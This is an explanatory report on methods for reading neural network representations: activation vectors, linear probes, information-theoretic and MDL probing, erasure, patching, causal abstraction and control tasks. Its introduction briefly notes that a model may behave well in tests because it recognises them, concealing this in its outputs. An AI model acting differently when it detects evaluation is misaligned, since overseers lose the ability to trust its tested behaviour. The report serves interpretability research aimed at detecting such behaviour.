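# Extracting and displaying what neural networks represent: methods and their limits

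## Representations and the two stages of reading them

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training procedure changes these gradually until the network does well on examples. An image classifier must label photographs correctly, and a language model must give high probability to the text that comes next. The trained network computes intermediate numbers as it turns each input into an output, and much of what it has learned shows up only in those intermediate numbers.

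Interpretability is the field that tries to make those intermediate numbers, and the calculations behind them, understandable to people. A hospital may want to know why a classifier flagged a scan, and a biologist may hope that an accurate model has picked up a pattern nobody has noticed yet. Another reason comes from AI safety, where a model may behave well in a test because it has learned to recognise tests, and its outputs alone would often not reveal this (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

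Reading a network's intermediate numbers takes two steps. The first is to calculate the quantity of interest from them, and the second is to present that quantity in a form a person can understand. The two steps can fail independently.

### Layers, neurons and activation vectors

A network processes its input in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and calculates a new list. A neuron is the unit that produces one number in the new list. It typically multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear rule, such as replacing a negative result with zero. An activation vector is the list of numbers that a layer produces for one input, or for one position in the input. A layer's representation is its activation vectors, considered as carriers of information.

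In an image network the positions are places in the picture. In a language model they are tokens, the words or fragments of words into which the software cuts a text. Most current language models are transformers, and a transformer keeps one running activation vector at each token position, the residual stream, from which every layer takes its input and to which every layer adds its result. Leaving out a normalisation step, Barez and colleagues write the update at layer ℓ as

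h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + A(ℓ) + M(ℓ)

where A(ℓ) is the output of the attention component, which moves information between positions, and M(ℓ) is the output of the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that transforms each position separately. The stream at any depth is therefore the starting vector for the token plus everything that the layers have added so far. Its width is usually several thousand numbers, according to Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explainer on methods for reading language models. A text of 1,000 tokens in a model with 50 layers and a width of 4,000 would produce 200 million numbers in the residual stream alone.

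A single coordinate of the residual stream usually has no meaning of its own, which is a bigger obstacle than the sheer quantity of numbers. Every component that takes input from the stream or adds to it does so through a matrix multiplication, so one can rotate the whole stream and build the matching rotation into the matrices without changing the function the network computes. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tested this in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. They trained a language model whose normalisation step treats all directions alike, then multiplied a random rotation into every matrix that touches the stream. The model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, was about 3.02 before the rotation and hardly moved. Training the same model from a different random start changed the loss much more.

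There are exceptions. In a model with 1,280 coordinates per position, Elhage and colleagues found that a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates that reached unusually large values. Models trained with the rotations built in performed just as well, so they suspected that the large values were a side effect of the training algorithm, though they could not prove it. Individual neurons inside an MLP also have a special standing, because the nonlinear rule acts on each one separately. Yet Barez and colleagues report that even these neurons often respond strongly to several concepts that a person would consider unrelated.

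Researchers therefore look for patterns across many coordinates. The simplest pattern is a direction, a fixed vector in the same space as the activation vectors. Researchers multiply the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and add up the products (the inner product), then use this score as a measure of how strongly some property is present. The working hypothesis that properties correspond to directions has good support for some concepts and known counterexamples for others.

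The methods in this report concern what a network represents, which is a narrower question than how it computes. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) compares an explanation of processing to a program's execution trace, and an explanation of representation to a description of the program's data structures. If a classifier labels a photograph "Labrador", whether one of its layers carries information about the shape of the ears is a question about representation, while whether and how the ears led to the label is a question about processing. Answering the first question doesn't settle the second, because the rest of the network may not use the information a layer carries. Representation is also easier to study. ResNet, a well-known image classifier, performs about ten billion operations on each picture, but these are organized into only about a hundred layers, each with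 between 64 and 2,048 channels of information per pixel.

### Extraction and display as two functions

Let h be an activation vector. Extraction is a function e that computes the quantity thought to matter from h, q = e(h), which can be a score, several scores, or a yes or no. Display is a function s that turns q into something a person can see or read, s(q), such as a bar, a map, a word or a paragraph.

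*Definitions, methods, and applications in interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) gives a standard statement of the idea of extraction. It defines interpretable machine learning as "the extraction of relevant knowledge from a machine-learning model" and sets two criteria for methods applied to a trained model. Descriptive accuracy is the degree to which a method objectively captures the relationships the model has learned. Relevancy requires that the result give a particular audience insight into a particular problem. A patient, a doctor, a biologist and a statistician may each need a different account of the same genomics model, though the accounts should be consistent. The paper mentions display only briefly, noting that analysts can show the extracted information with standard tools such as scatter plots and histograms.

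A histogram is often not enough to show what a network that classifies photographs represents. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) treats an interface as a collection of elements, each with a type of content, such as activations, and a style of presentation. Its main example is the semantic dictionary, built for the image classifier GoogLeNet. The content is the list of neuron activations at one place in a picture, sorted by size. The presentation replaces each neuron's index number with a synthetic image of what excites that neuron, so a reader looking at a photograph of a dog sees something like a floppy ear instead of a number.

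The line between extraction and display is partly conventional. A layer of GoogLeNet has tens of thousands of neuron activations, too many to look at, so Olah and colleagues merged them into a small number of groups. They used matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table of numbers with a few recurring patterns. They call this an interface decision, but it is also a computation on activation vectors that discards information before anyone draws anything, so it counts as extraction under the definitions above.

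A small example with four coordinates shows how the functions fit together. Suppose a language model has taken in the sentence "Bring an umbrella, it is pouring", and the activation vector at the last token is

h = (1, 2, 0, 2).

Suppose also that somebody has found a direction for the property "this text is about rain",

w = (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5).

Its length is 1, since the four squares of 0.25 add up to 1. The score is

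0.5×1 + 0.5×2 − 0.5×0 + 0.5×2 = 2.5.

No single coordinate of h equals this number. Rotating the axes so that w lies along the first one can turn h into (2.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1.5) and w into (1, 0, 0, 0). All four coordinates of h have changed, but the score is still 2.5. A score along a direction is therefore unchanged by the rotations that make raw coordinates uninformative.

Extraction ends with the score of 2.5, which a designer might then display as a bar. Because h has length 3, it cannot score above 3 on a direction of length 1, so the designer might set the top of the scale at 3 and draw the bar five-sixths full. Another designer might set the top at the highest score found in a large collection of texts. If that were 10, the same 2.5 would fill a quarter of the bar and look weak.

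A second display is a set of inputs that score highly on w, such as "The match was abandoned after the downpour" and "Wipers on full, we crawled home". These examples show far more than a bar does about what the direction responds to, but nothing about the umbrella sentence, because the list stays the same whether that sentence scores 2.5 or 0.1. The third display is a single word, "rain". It is the quickest to read, but it gives only one interpretation of examples that would also fit "wet roads" or "bad weather".

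None of these displays can recover information that extraction dropped. For example, the vector (5, 0, 0, 0) scores 2.5 on w, the same as h. If e(h) = e(h′), then s(e(h)) = s(e(h′)), so a person looking at the display cannot tell the two vectors apart. The squared length of h is 9, of which 6.25 lies along w. The score does not capture the remaining 2.75, which lies in directions perpendicular to w.

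### Extraction, display, reader

If extraction goes wrong, q measures something other than what its user thinks it measures. The value 2.5 is calculated correctly, but if every rainy text used to find w also described an outdoor scene, w may be a direction for outdoor scenes rather than rain. Testing for stability is a partial check. Murdoch and colleagues advise against interpreting any part of a model that is not stable under reasonable small changes to the data or the model.

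In a display error, q is sound but the picture or text misrepresents it. The two scales for the bar are nearly an example. Olah and colleagues describe a case from their own work. Their grid of images showed what the network detected at each place in a photograph but not how strongly, so they scaled each cell according to the magnitude of its activation vector. They argue that words carry a similar risk. GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors, which seem to differ in the droop and length of the ear and in what surrounds it, and the label "floppy ear" would hide these differences.

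A reader can still draw the wrong conclusion when both functions work correctly. Someone who sees "rain" beside a sentence may take the sentence to mean that it is raining, although "no rain is expected" could score just as high on a direction for the topic. Olah and colleagues hold the designer partly responsible for such mistakes, arguing that a trustworthy interface should not lead users to draw wrong conclusions from correct information. Gilpin and colleagues relay a related warning that people prefer simpler explanations, so a researcher who relies on their judgments may end up building persuasive systems. Asking people whether an explanation is clear therefore does little to reveal errors in earlier steps.

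Besides these three sources of error, a statement on a screen can be false because the network itself is wrong. If an image classifier mistakes a lawn sprinkler for rain, a high score on a rain direction is accurate about the network, even though there is no rain. Murdoch and colleagues treat this kind of error separately, under predictive accuracy, which is how well the model fits the world.

### An early system with both stages

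Qi, Khorram and Li (2017) designed the Sparse Reconstruction Autoencoder for image classifiers in *Embedding Deep Networks into Visual Explanations*. It is now mainly of historical interest, but it includes both stages in full. They used it to explain VGG19, an image classifier that they had adapted to recognise 200 species of bird. For each species they trained a small additional network on a layer of 4,096 numbers, leaving VGG19 itself unchanged. The additional network compresses the 4,096 numbers into five, whose weighted sum has to reproduce VGG19's score for that species.

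The additional network could meet that requirement trivially by copying the score into one of its five outputs, which would be perfectly faithful but explain nothing. Qi and colleagues therefore also required that the five numbers allow a partial reconstruction of the original layer. A full reconstruction would include much that has nothing to do with the species. If Q is the average squared error on one of the 4,096 coordinates, the training penalty for that coordinate is log(1 + qQ), where q is a constant. With q = 1, increasing the error from 1 to 10 raises the penalty only from 0.69 to 2.40, so training can leave large errors on some coordinates and concentrate on the rest. (Later sparse autoencoders instead limit how many features are active at once.) A further term encourages the five features to vary independently of one another.

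The display is a set of heatmaps, one for each of the five features. An existing technique traces each feature's activation back through VGG19 to the pixels of the photograph and colours the region responsible. A number above each map gives the feature's contribution to the score. For a European goldfinch, one map highlighted the golden feathers, with a contribution of 63.1, and another highlighted the red forehead, with a contribution of 15.2.

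Qi and colleagues judged the extraction by replacing VGG19's score with the approximated one, which left the classification of test photographs unchanged in 99.99% of cases. Lasso, a statistical method that selects a few of the original 4,096 coordinates, reached 71.5%, which fits the earlier point that single coordinates are poor units. To test the heatmaps, they blacked out everything outside the highlighted regions, filled the gaps with an automatic retouching algorithm and ran VGG19 on the resulting images. Accuracy fell only from 88% to 84%, whereas using a single heatmap of the whole prediction gave 67%. Five maps can cover more of a bird than one, so part of that advantage may come from showing a larger area.

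People chose the phrases "golden feathers" and "red forehead" after looking at the maps. A heatmap shows where a feature responds, but the feature might be responding to the colour, texture or outline there. The follow-up paper *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports a user study in which the explanations significantly improved people's performance at telling apart several visually similar kinds of gull. That is better evidence than a participant's opinion that a map looks sensible. But the study measures the combined effect of extraction, display and reader, and people can get better at sorting gulls by learning where to look, without understanding what the network represents there.

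## What it means for a representation to contain knowledge

Suppose a researcher trains a small classifier, called a probe, on a language model's activation vectors, and the probe learns to tell texts about rain from other texts, including texts it did not see in training. Saying that the model knows when a text is about rain could then mean several different things.

A property of the input, such as whether a text describes rainy weather, may be encoded in a network's activation vectors. This requires only that some function, however complicated, could compute the property from them. The property may be readable, meaning that a simple function is enough. The network may use the property, meaning that its output depends on this information. The network may also be able to misrepresent the property, so that an activation vector marks a text about dry weather as rainy and the later layers treat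 it as rainy.

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives three criteria for saying that a network's activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible in principle for an activation vector to misrepresent the property. She offers these as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a strict definition. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adopt the same criteria. Harding's information criterion covers both "encoded" and "readable", but the two are worth separating because almost everything turns out to be encoded.

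The argument from a successful probe to knowledge of a property P then runs as follows:

1. A probe predicts P from a layer's activation vectors on new inputs.
2. So the layer carries information about P.
3. The information is in a form that the rest of the network could use.
4. The rest of the network does use it.
5. The network uses it as a representation of P, which can be right or wrong.
6. So the network knows P.

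### Carrying information

Information theory gives the step from a successful probe to information in the layer an exact meaning. The entropy H(P) is the uncertainty about P before anyone looks at the layer, and H(P | h) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing the activation vector h. The mutual information is the difference:

I(P; h) = H(P) − H(P | h)

If half of all texts are about rain, H(P) is 1 bit. A probe's average log loss, which penalizes giving low probability to the right answer, cannot fall below H(P | h). A probe with a loss of 0.2 bits on new texts therefore shows that the layer carries at least 0.8 bits of information about whether a text is about rain.

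One objection is that the probe may have learned to recognise rain from its own training examples, instead of finding something the network had already computed. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) reply in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that this distinction does not exist in information theory. No probe can predict P from h unless h carries information about P, so researchers who want to measure that information should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex.

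This reply saves the step but makes its conclusion nearly empty. The network calculates h from the input x, and calculation cannot add information about P that x did not already contain. This is the data processing inequality:

I(P; h) ≤ I(P; x)

No layer contains more information about P than the input does. (The same limit applies to language models that describe activation vectors in prose, since the input text may already contain whatever they report.) Pimentel and colleagues also showed when the two amounts are equal. If the language model BERT gives a different vector to every word in every sentence, which is a mild assumption, its calculation is reversible and its vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence. A perfect probe could then reconstruct the sentence and analyze its grammar from scratch, so its success would reflect a fact about language and reveal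 nothing about BERT.

Real probes fall well short of this. The same paper compared how much information BERT and fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context, contain about parts of speech. BERT's vector determines the word, so in theory it contains at least as much information as fastText's. Yet the estimate for BERT was lower in six of eleven languages, because the probes could not extract everything from a limited training set. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should study how easy information is to extract, and that they needed a rigorous definition of this ease.

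### Being easy to read

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had proposed a definition that can fill this role. They limit the reader to a family V of allowed prediction functions, such as all linear classifiers. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average log loss that any member of the family can reach:

H_V(P | h) = inf over f in V of E[−log f\[h](P)]

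Here f\[h](P) is the probability that f gives to the true value of P after seeing h, and E is the average over inputs. H_V(P | ∅) is the same quantity for a reader who sees nothing. Usable information is the difference:

I_V(h → P) = H_V(P | ∅) − H_V(P | h)

The family must also allow its reader to ignore h, which guarantees that usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, the data processing inequality no longer holds, so processing can increase usable information. For example, an encrypted message contains all the information in the original, but a reader who cannot break the code can use almost none of it until the message is decrypted.

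A neural network layer can make information usable to a linear classifier without adding any. Suppose a layer's representation h consists of two independent numbers a and b, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and let P be whether they match. Together a and b determine P, so the mutual information I(P; h) is 1 bit. But a linear classifier given only a and b can't get a lower log loss than it would by always predicting 50%, so the information usable by linear classifiers is 0. If the next layer adds the product ab, a linear classifier can predict P exactly, and the usable information rises to 1 bit while the total stays the same.

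*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) instead limits the amount of training data available to the reader. Its measure does not obey the data processing inequality either.

One objection to usable information is that the researcher chooses V, while what matters is what the later layers can read. Harding therefore wants probes that could plausibly stand in for those layers. Linear probes are a common choice because evidence suggests that networks often decode information linearly, but she treats this choice as provisional and the general problem as open. Even with a good choice of V, a successful probe shows only that the network could use the information. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compared models whose training task required a property, such as the tense of a verb, with models whose task did not. Probes recovered the property about equally well from both.

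### Testing use with interventions

To find out whether a network uses information, researchers change an activation vector while the network runs and see what happens to the output. The umbrella sentence from the previous section had h = (1, 2, 0, 2), and its score on the rain direction w = (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5) was 2.5. Erasing the direction means subtracting the part of h that lies along it:

h − 2.5w = (1, 2, 0, 2) − (1.25, 1.25, −1.25, 1.25) = (−0.25, 0.75, 1.25, 0.75)

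The new score on w is −0.125 + 0.375 − 0.625 + 0.375 = 0. Everything perpendicular to w is unchanged. If the model was about to predict "wet" and now gives it a much lower probability, that is evidence that the later layers were using this direction.

Another method, activation patching, swaps in activations from a different input. The researcher runs the model on "Bring sunglasses, it is glaring", stores the activation vector and puts it in place of h during the umbrella run. The researcher can also swap only the score. If the sunglasses sentence scores 0.5 on w, the patched vector is h − 2w = (0, 1, 1, 1). Swapping the whole vector has the advantage of using one that the network actually produces. But the two inputs should differ only in the property under test, and Harding points out that such pairs are readily available only in toy settings. The method also assumes that the network represented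 the second input correctly.

Steering adds a vector instead. Adding 2w to h gives (2, 3, −1, 3), which scores 4.5. This increases the length of h from 3 to about 4.8, so the later layers may be receiving a vector unlike those they normally process. Strange output may then result from the size of the added vector and have nothing to do with rain.

Harding therefore requires the output to get worse in a way that fits the property, rather than merely change. If an intervention removes the information about singular and plural, the model should give "is" and "are" similar probabilities after "the man with the children". If it instead gives "was" a high probability, the intervention has damaged something else.

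In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) applied erasure to BERT. They trained a linear classifier to predict a grammatical property from the final layer and erased the directions it relied on. They repeated this with new classifiers until accuracy was within about a percentage point of always guessing the most common label. They then measured how well BERT could still predict words, and compared this with the effect of erasing the same number of random directions. The table shows four of their six properties, with accuracies in per cent.

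| Property | Probe accuracy | Guessing the most common label | Directions erased | Word prediction before | After erasing the property | After erasing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
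| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

There is good evidence that BERT uses part of speech to predict hidden words. Erasing part-of-speech information from its representations damaged its predictions far more than erasing random directions did. After the erasure, BERT predicted words of the wrong part of speech, such as "rotate" for "and", "say" for "of" and "final" for "a".

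Elazar and colleagues' conclusion that grammatical relations matter too is less convincing. BERT's vectors have only 768 coordinates, so erasing 738 directions destroys nearly everything, whichever directions they are. When words were hidden, erasing the property and erasing random directions both left an accuracy of 4.67%. By the paper's own rule, there is no evidence that the model uses the property if erasing random directions does as much damage.

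More generally, a probe may rely on features that don't belong to the concept it is meant to detect. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that this is likely even when the concept's own features would be enough for perfect accuracy. Using such a probe to erase the concept can leave part of it in place and, in the worst case, destroy all the features the network needs for its task.

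### Leftovers and spare copies

Information about where phrases start is encoded in BERT's final layer and easy to read there, yet erasing it didn't hurt word prediction at all. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT processes phrase boundaries at an earlier stage, which would mean the information in the final layer is left over. Their experiments with hidden words partly support this. Erasing phrase boundaries hurt prediction most in the middle layers, though the loss was small for phrase starts. A claim that a model uses some information therefore always applies to a particular layer and task, since the same information can be essential in one layer and unused in another.

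The network may still use the property despite a null result like this one, because it may store a second copy. Suppose the model also stores information about rain along v = (−0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which is perpendicular to w. The umbrella vector scores 1.5 on v both before and after the erasure, so later layers that read v would be unaffected. Repeated erasure is meant to remove such copies, but the version that Elazar and colleagues used removes only what a linear classifier can find. Harding notes that a non-linear probe can still recover the property afterwards.

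Later layers can also undo the erasure. When Elazar and colleagues erased part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words unmasked, the accuracy of probes on the following layers fell by only about 6 to 13 percentage points. Those layers may have recomputed the part of speech from the word itself, or recovered it from a form that the erasure had missed. A null result is stronger evidence if probes confirm that the property stays missing in later layers and the test uses inputs on which the right output depends on that property.

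### Random networks and maps that are too flexible

An untrained network with random weights is a good test case because it has learned nothing. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that, ignoring rounding, a transformer with random weights almost surely gives every input a different activation vector, so its activations encode every property of the input. Some properties may be readable too, since the residual stream still contains the starting vector for each token. But a random network performs no task, so it would be odd to say that it uses a property or gets one wrong.

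An intervention can nevertheless suggest that it does. Sutter and colleagues studied causal abstraction, in which researchers write down a simple algorithm and test whether the network implements it. In one task, the network had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm's one intermediate variable records whether the giver was named first or second, and the algorithm outputs the other name.

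To look for this variable in a network, the researchers train a reversible function, called the alignment map, that converts an activation vector into new coordinates and reserves some of them for the variable. They swap those coordinates between two inputs, convert back to an activation vector and run the rest of the network. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the network's output matches what the algorithm would give after the same swap. If the map is a rotation, swapping the coordinates means swapping scores along a few directions. Sutter and colleagues also allowed the map to be a neural network.

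These flexible maps reached 100% accuracy on language models with random weights, which cannot do the task at all. On a different task, comparing pairs of inputs, they reached over 80% on small networks with random weights. For any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task, a perfect map provably exists under fairly weak assumptions. The main ones are that each layer keeps all information about the input and that, for each output, every layer has some activation vector that produces it. A complex enough map can then identify both inputs and send each swap to a vector that produces the desired answer, so the map performs the computation that is attributed to the network.

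The proof does not show whether anyone could learn such a map from limited data or whether it would work on new inputs. The maps in the experiments worked on new sentences but failed when those sentences used names that had not appeared in training. Testing on inputs unlike the training data therefore gives some protection against such maps.

Another option is to allow only linear maps. In a language model with 410 million parameters, linear maps reached near-perfect accuracy only at the end of training, while a flexible map succeeded from the start. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but admit they cannot formally justify preferring linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had yet found a causal variable stored non-linearly in a large pretrained language model, though some had been found in small recurrent networks. This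 is modest support for the linear restriction, because researchers have mostly searched with linear tools.

Linear maps can also mislead, as *Parasite Features* (2026) shows with a language model that has one extra neuron. The neuron registers the gender of a sentence's subject and has no downstream effect. A separate direction, which registers whether the subject is singular or plural, does control the verb. One can then swap scores along a direction halfway between the two.

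Suppose the neuron's value is −3 for one gender and 3 for the other, and the coordinate along the number direction is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. Swapping between two singular subjects of different gender changes both coordinates by 3, which moves the number coordinate from −1 to 2, well into the plural range. The verb changes as a result, so gender appears to have caused the change.

### Getting it wrong

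*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that, for the philosopher Fred Dretske, a signal can carry the information that there is a fire only if there really is one, so information in his sense is never false. Mutual information is more permissive, so a smoke alarm that burnt toast occasionally sets off still carries information about fires. But this correlation alone does not explain why an alarm set off by toast counts as a mistake.

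For Harding, whether an activation vector misrepresents a word depends on how the rest of the system responds to it. In her example, BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, the researcher changes the vector until probes classify the word as a noun, keeping other properties as constant as possible. If BERT then assigns the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical, the original vector misrepresented the word. If the probability doesn't rise, the probe that classified the word as a verb may have been wrong. The test can therefore help distinguish a network's mistakes from errors in extracting what it represents.

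Not everyone thinks the misrepresentation criterion is necessary. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out, arguing that misrepresentation does not explain a failure by itself. It also objects to defining representation relative to a task, because the resulting claims are less general. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) finds the criterion redundant for its purposes. These objections concern how to define representation, so the practical reason for looking at errors still holds.

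None of these tests can establish that a network knows P. Besides accuracy and use, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* requires that a belief fit with related beliefs and that the model represent truth in the same way across different subjects. Harding limits her account to parts of a network and makes no claim about what the model as a whole believes. If the rain direction passed every test in this section, that would show that a layer represents the topic of a text and that later layers rely on this representation, but not that the model believes it is raining.

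## Reading out a concept chosen in advance

The earlier examples took the rain direction w as given. To find such a direction, a researcher first chooses the concept and collects texts, say 1,000, half of them about rain. The researcher labels each text as about rain or not, runs the language model on it without changing the model, and stores the activation vector from one layer and one position, such as the last token.

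### Training a linear probe

A linear probe converts an activation vector into a probability:

p(rain | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here w·h is the score of h on the direction w, and b is a constant that sets the threshold. Training starts from arbitrary values of w and b and adjusts them step by step to lower the log loss on the labelled examples. If training ended with the w used earlier and b = −1.25, a text scoring 1.25 would get a probability of 50%, and the umbrella sentence, which scores 2.5, would get 78%. With more than two labels, the probe has one direction per label and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

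A linear probe on a layer with 4,000 coordinates has so many adjustable weights that it can typically fit 1,000 training texts perfectly, even if the labels are random. The researcher therefore measures accuracy on new texts and compares it with the accuracy of always guessing the most common label.

Repeating the procedure at every layer shows where a concept becomes readable. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues did this for image classification in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). Linear classifiers recognised colours well from any layer, but their accuracy on more abstract concepts, such as objects, rose in the later layers.

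### Directions from averages and from example pictures

A simpler method needs no training at all. The researcher averages the activation vectors of the rainy texts, averages those of the others, and subtracts:

d = μ(rain) − μ(other)

If the averages are (1.5, 1.5, 0, 1.5) and (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5), the difference is (1, 1, −1, 1), which is twice w. This difference-of-means direction works with very few examples, but it ignores how much the vectors vary within each group. If one coordinate varies widely for reasons unrelated to rain, such as the length of the text, a chance difference in its average can tilt the direction. A trained probe can learn to give that coordinate little weight, given enough examples.

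Kim and colleagues wanted to know how much a concept matters to a classifier's decision. To study stripes, they collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, and train a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart from a layer's activation vectors. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is the concept activation vector, v. Let z(h) be the raw score, or logit, that the rest of the network gives to the class "zebra" when it continues from the activation vector h. The sensitivity of that class to stripes is

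S = lim(ε→0) [z(h + εv) − z(h)] / ε = ∇z(h) · v

where v has length 1 and ∇z(h) lists how fast the logit changes with each coordinate of h. The same formula applies to the umbrella sentence. If the gradient of the logit for "wet" is (0.4, 0, 0.2, 0.2), the sensitivity to w is 0.2 + 0 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so a step of 0.1 along w would raise the logit by about 0.02. The score of 2.5 measures how strongly the layer registers rain, and the sensitivity measures how much a little more of it would push the output towards "wet".

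To summarise a whole class, Kim and colleagues report the share of its pictures for which S is positive. This score ignores the size of the effect, so a concept with a tiny positive effect on every zebra picture gets the maximum of 1. The direction may also be meaningless, because any set of pictures, even a random one, produces one. Kim and colleagues therefore retrain the classifier, typically 500 times, each time against different random pictures, and keep the concept only if the resulting scores differ significantly from 0.5. They rejected "dotted" on this test, although it had scored high for zebras in one layer.

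Researchers tested the concept scores on a case where the right answer was roughly known. They trained four networks on pictures with captions that were wrong to varying degrees, then removed the captions to see which networks had depended on them. The scores for picture and caption closely matched the dependence they found. In a more practical example, a classifier for diabetic eye disease was sensitive to aneurysms when grading mild cases, although doctors associate them with a more severe grade. The classifier did often overrate mild cases as moderate.

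The direction depends on the example pictures, not on the word the researcher had in mind. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes using a direction learned from pictures of CEOs, the top three were pinstripes. The direction had probably captured suits and ties. Re-running the training against new random pictures would not reveal this, because the CEO pictures would still show suits.

### Control tasks

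An accurate probe may have worked out the concept for itself from simpler information in the layer. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured a probe's capacity to do so. They used ELMo, a language model from 2018, and a collection of newspaper sentences in which every word has one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag and kept it wherever the word appeared. If "equipment" drew the tag for verbs, it counted as a verb in every sentence. No grammar can predict these tags, so a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

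selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The table gives results for ELMo's first layer, in per cent.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe scores a tenth of a point higher than the linear one on the real task, but it is also far better at memorising random labels. Its mistakes suggest where the gain came from. It often tagged the "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name, which the linear probe seldom did. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the larger probe detects a plural ending and a proper name separately and then combines them, in which case the combination would come from the probe and not from ELMo. The most popular way to restrain such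 probes is dropout, which randomly switches off parts of them during training. It did not reliably help, but shrinking the hidden layer to 10 neurons did.

Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. A linear probe for part of speech had an accuracy of 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but its selectivity was 26.0 on the first and 31.4 on the second. Hewitt and Liang explain that individual words are easier to recognise in the first layer, so a probe can use them as a shortcut to the part of speech. They leave open which layer represents parts of speech better.

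A control task detects only the shortcut that it imitates, so other shortcuts need their own controls. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on activation vectors from a model's written reasoning to predict whether patching in a given vector will succeed. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels among vectors from the same position. AUROC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. All 50 probes had a higher AUROC than their shuffled controls, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

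*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether success on random tags reflects only the probe. Its method, which prompts the language model for the property instead of training a separate classifier, reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags, only 19.80 points lower than on real ones. This made it the least selective method tested by Hewitt and Liang's measure, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. Predicting random tags requires the identity of each word, which the representation contains, so low selectivity can partly reflect the representation.

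### Counting the bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, penalize the probe's complexity instead of limiting the probe in advance. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the activation vectors, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they shared a probe that gave a label probability p, sending that label would take −log₂ p bits, so a confident correct prediction would take few bits. But Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to get it to him.

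The online code avoids sending the probe. Alice sends a first block of t₁ labels at the full price of log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of possible labels. Both then train the same probe on that block, use it to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue:

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i+1 | their activation vectors)

Here pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. For example, 1,000 rain labels might be split into blocks of 100, 400 and 500, where the first block takes 100 bits to encode. If a probe on one layer then uses 0.3 bits per label in the second block and 0.2 in the third, the total is 100 + 120 + 100 = 320 bits. If a probe on another layer uses 0.9 and then 0.2, the total is 560. The two probes end up equally good, but the first probe learns the pattern from far fewer examples.

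The variational code directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights and adds them to the bits needed to describe the labels given those weights. Weights that need little precision take fewer bits. Training minimises the total and removes neurons that would add more bits than they save.

Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment on ELMo's initial word vectors, which ignore context. A standard probe with two hidden layers was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, 96.3% against 93.7%. Code length ranked the tasks correctly, with 163 kilobits for real tags and 267 for random ones using the variational code, and 173 and 302 using the online code. Across ten probe designs, accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly eight times and code length never did. After pruning, the probe for real tags had hidden layers of 33 and 49 neurons, while the one for random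 tags had 214 and 137. Pruning therefore removes the need to pick a probe size by hand.

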